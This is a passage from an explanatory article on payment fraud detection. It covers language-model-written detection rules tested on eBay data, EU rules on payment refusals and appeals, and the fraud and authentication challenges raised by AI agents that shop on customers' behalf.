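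They also tested the method on past payments with an older production model. They wrote and calibrated the rules using data from February 2026 and left them unchanged from March to September. Over those seven months, the rules raised precision at equal recall by an average of 5.6 percentage points and recall at equal precision by 13.2. The precision gain was positive every month, though the uncertainty range included zero in two of them. These averages cover the high thresholds that matter most to eBay. At lower thresholds, the rules made the detector slightly worse.

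The choice of language model mattered a lot. One raised recall by 3.9 points on eBay's experimental detector but lowered it on six of the seven tests with a public dataset, while another did the reverse. Combining all three models gave more stable results, but made almost no difference on the public data. Qu and colleagues didn't compare their method with conventional software that finds rules in data, so it's unclear how much the language models contributed.

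Nobody has tested the rules against an adaptive attacker. The prompt asked the models to imagine fraudsters, but no simulated fraudster responded to the finished rules, and eBay hasn't deployed them. The seven months of good results therefore show that the rules remained useful while fraudsters had no reason to avoid them. If the rules were used to block payments, fraudsters could learn from the declines and change whatever triggered them.

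Speed is still a good reason to use rules like these. A bank can read a rule, estimate its false alarms from past payments and switch it off if it fails. Supervisors also care about such changes. In 2023, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority told banks to have adjustments to model outputs independently reviewed if they use their own models to set capital requirements. A bank could approve an urgent rule quickly but have it expire unless a reviewer renews it.

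### Mistakes, reasons and appeals

Each added layer can also stop honest payments. Two layers that each wrongly stop 1% of honest payments will together stop about 2% if their errors are independent. If both stop the same customers' payments, the total stays at 1%, but those customers may struggle to use their accounts at all.

The EU's AI Act does little to protect fraud detectors. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so its requirement that high-risk systems resist data poisoning and model evasion doesn't normally apply to fraud detectors.

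Under the Council of the European Union's text of the Payment Services Regulation, a bank that refuses a payment would have to give specific reasons and, where applicable, explain how to correct the problem, unless another law forbids this. If it blocks a card, it would have two business days to check whether the reasons still hold. Customers who want a card unblocked would have a right to free help from a person, at least during business hours. These rights matter most to someone whose phone has just been stolen, who may be unable to authenticate automatically.

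Giving specific reasons would also inform a thief who controls the account, as detailed decline codes would. The bank could tell the customer that it doubts the recipient without revealing the exact rule, but it's unclear how much detail would count as specific.

The text also states that an unusual payment alone is not enough to justify suspicion of fraud. Many detectors mainly measure how unusual a payment is, so a bank may need further evidence before it can act on a high score. But if the bank has good reason to suspect fraud and lets the payment through, it must cover the customer's loss. According to The Portugal Brief, a bank would also have 15 business days to refund victims of criminals who pose as the bank. Refunds protect customers even when every other layer fails, but they also give banks a reason to decline more payments.

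### When an AI agent makes the payment

Some customers now let AI agents shop and pay for them. An agent may connect from a data centre at three in the morning, fill in a form in a second and run the same software as thousands of other customers' agents. This looks a lot like card testing to a detector trained on human behaviour. When an agent is buying, typing speed and device reveal little about the customer, but the amount, the recipient and past purchases remain useful.

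If a bank declines payments made by AI agents, it will block honest customers, but if it learns to trust those payments, criminals can exploit that trust by posing as agents. Card networks are trying to make agents identifiable. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an agent signs its requests cryptographically so that a merchant can recognise it. The signature can't prove that the customer wanted the purchase or that no malicious website misled the agent.

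Authentication is also harder to apply when an agent pays. The Council of the European Union's text requires strong authentication for a remote payment to be tied to a specific amount and recipient. A customer who asks an agent to book any flight under €300 knows neither in advance. They could approve the final booking on their phone, which keeps the protection but is less convenient. The low-risk exemption might avoid that step, but the bank would then rely on the score when some of its behavioural features are least informative.

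A spending limit avoids much of this difficulty. The new regulation would let customers set a separate limit for each payment instrument. If a card token issued to an agent counts as a payment instrument, the customer could cap it at €300, and neither an agent's mistake nor a manipulated score could push spending above that amount.
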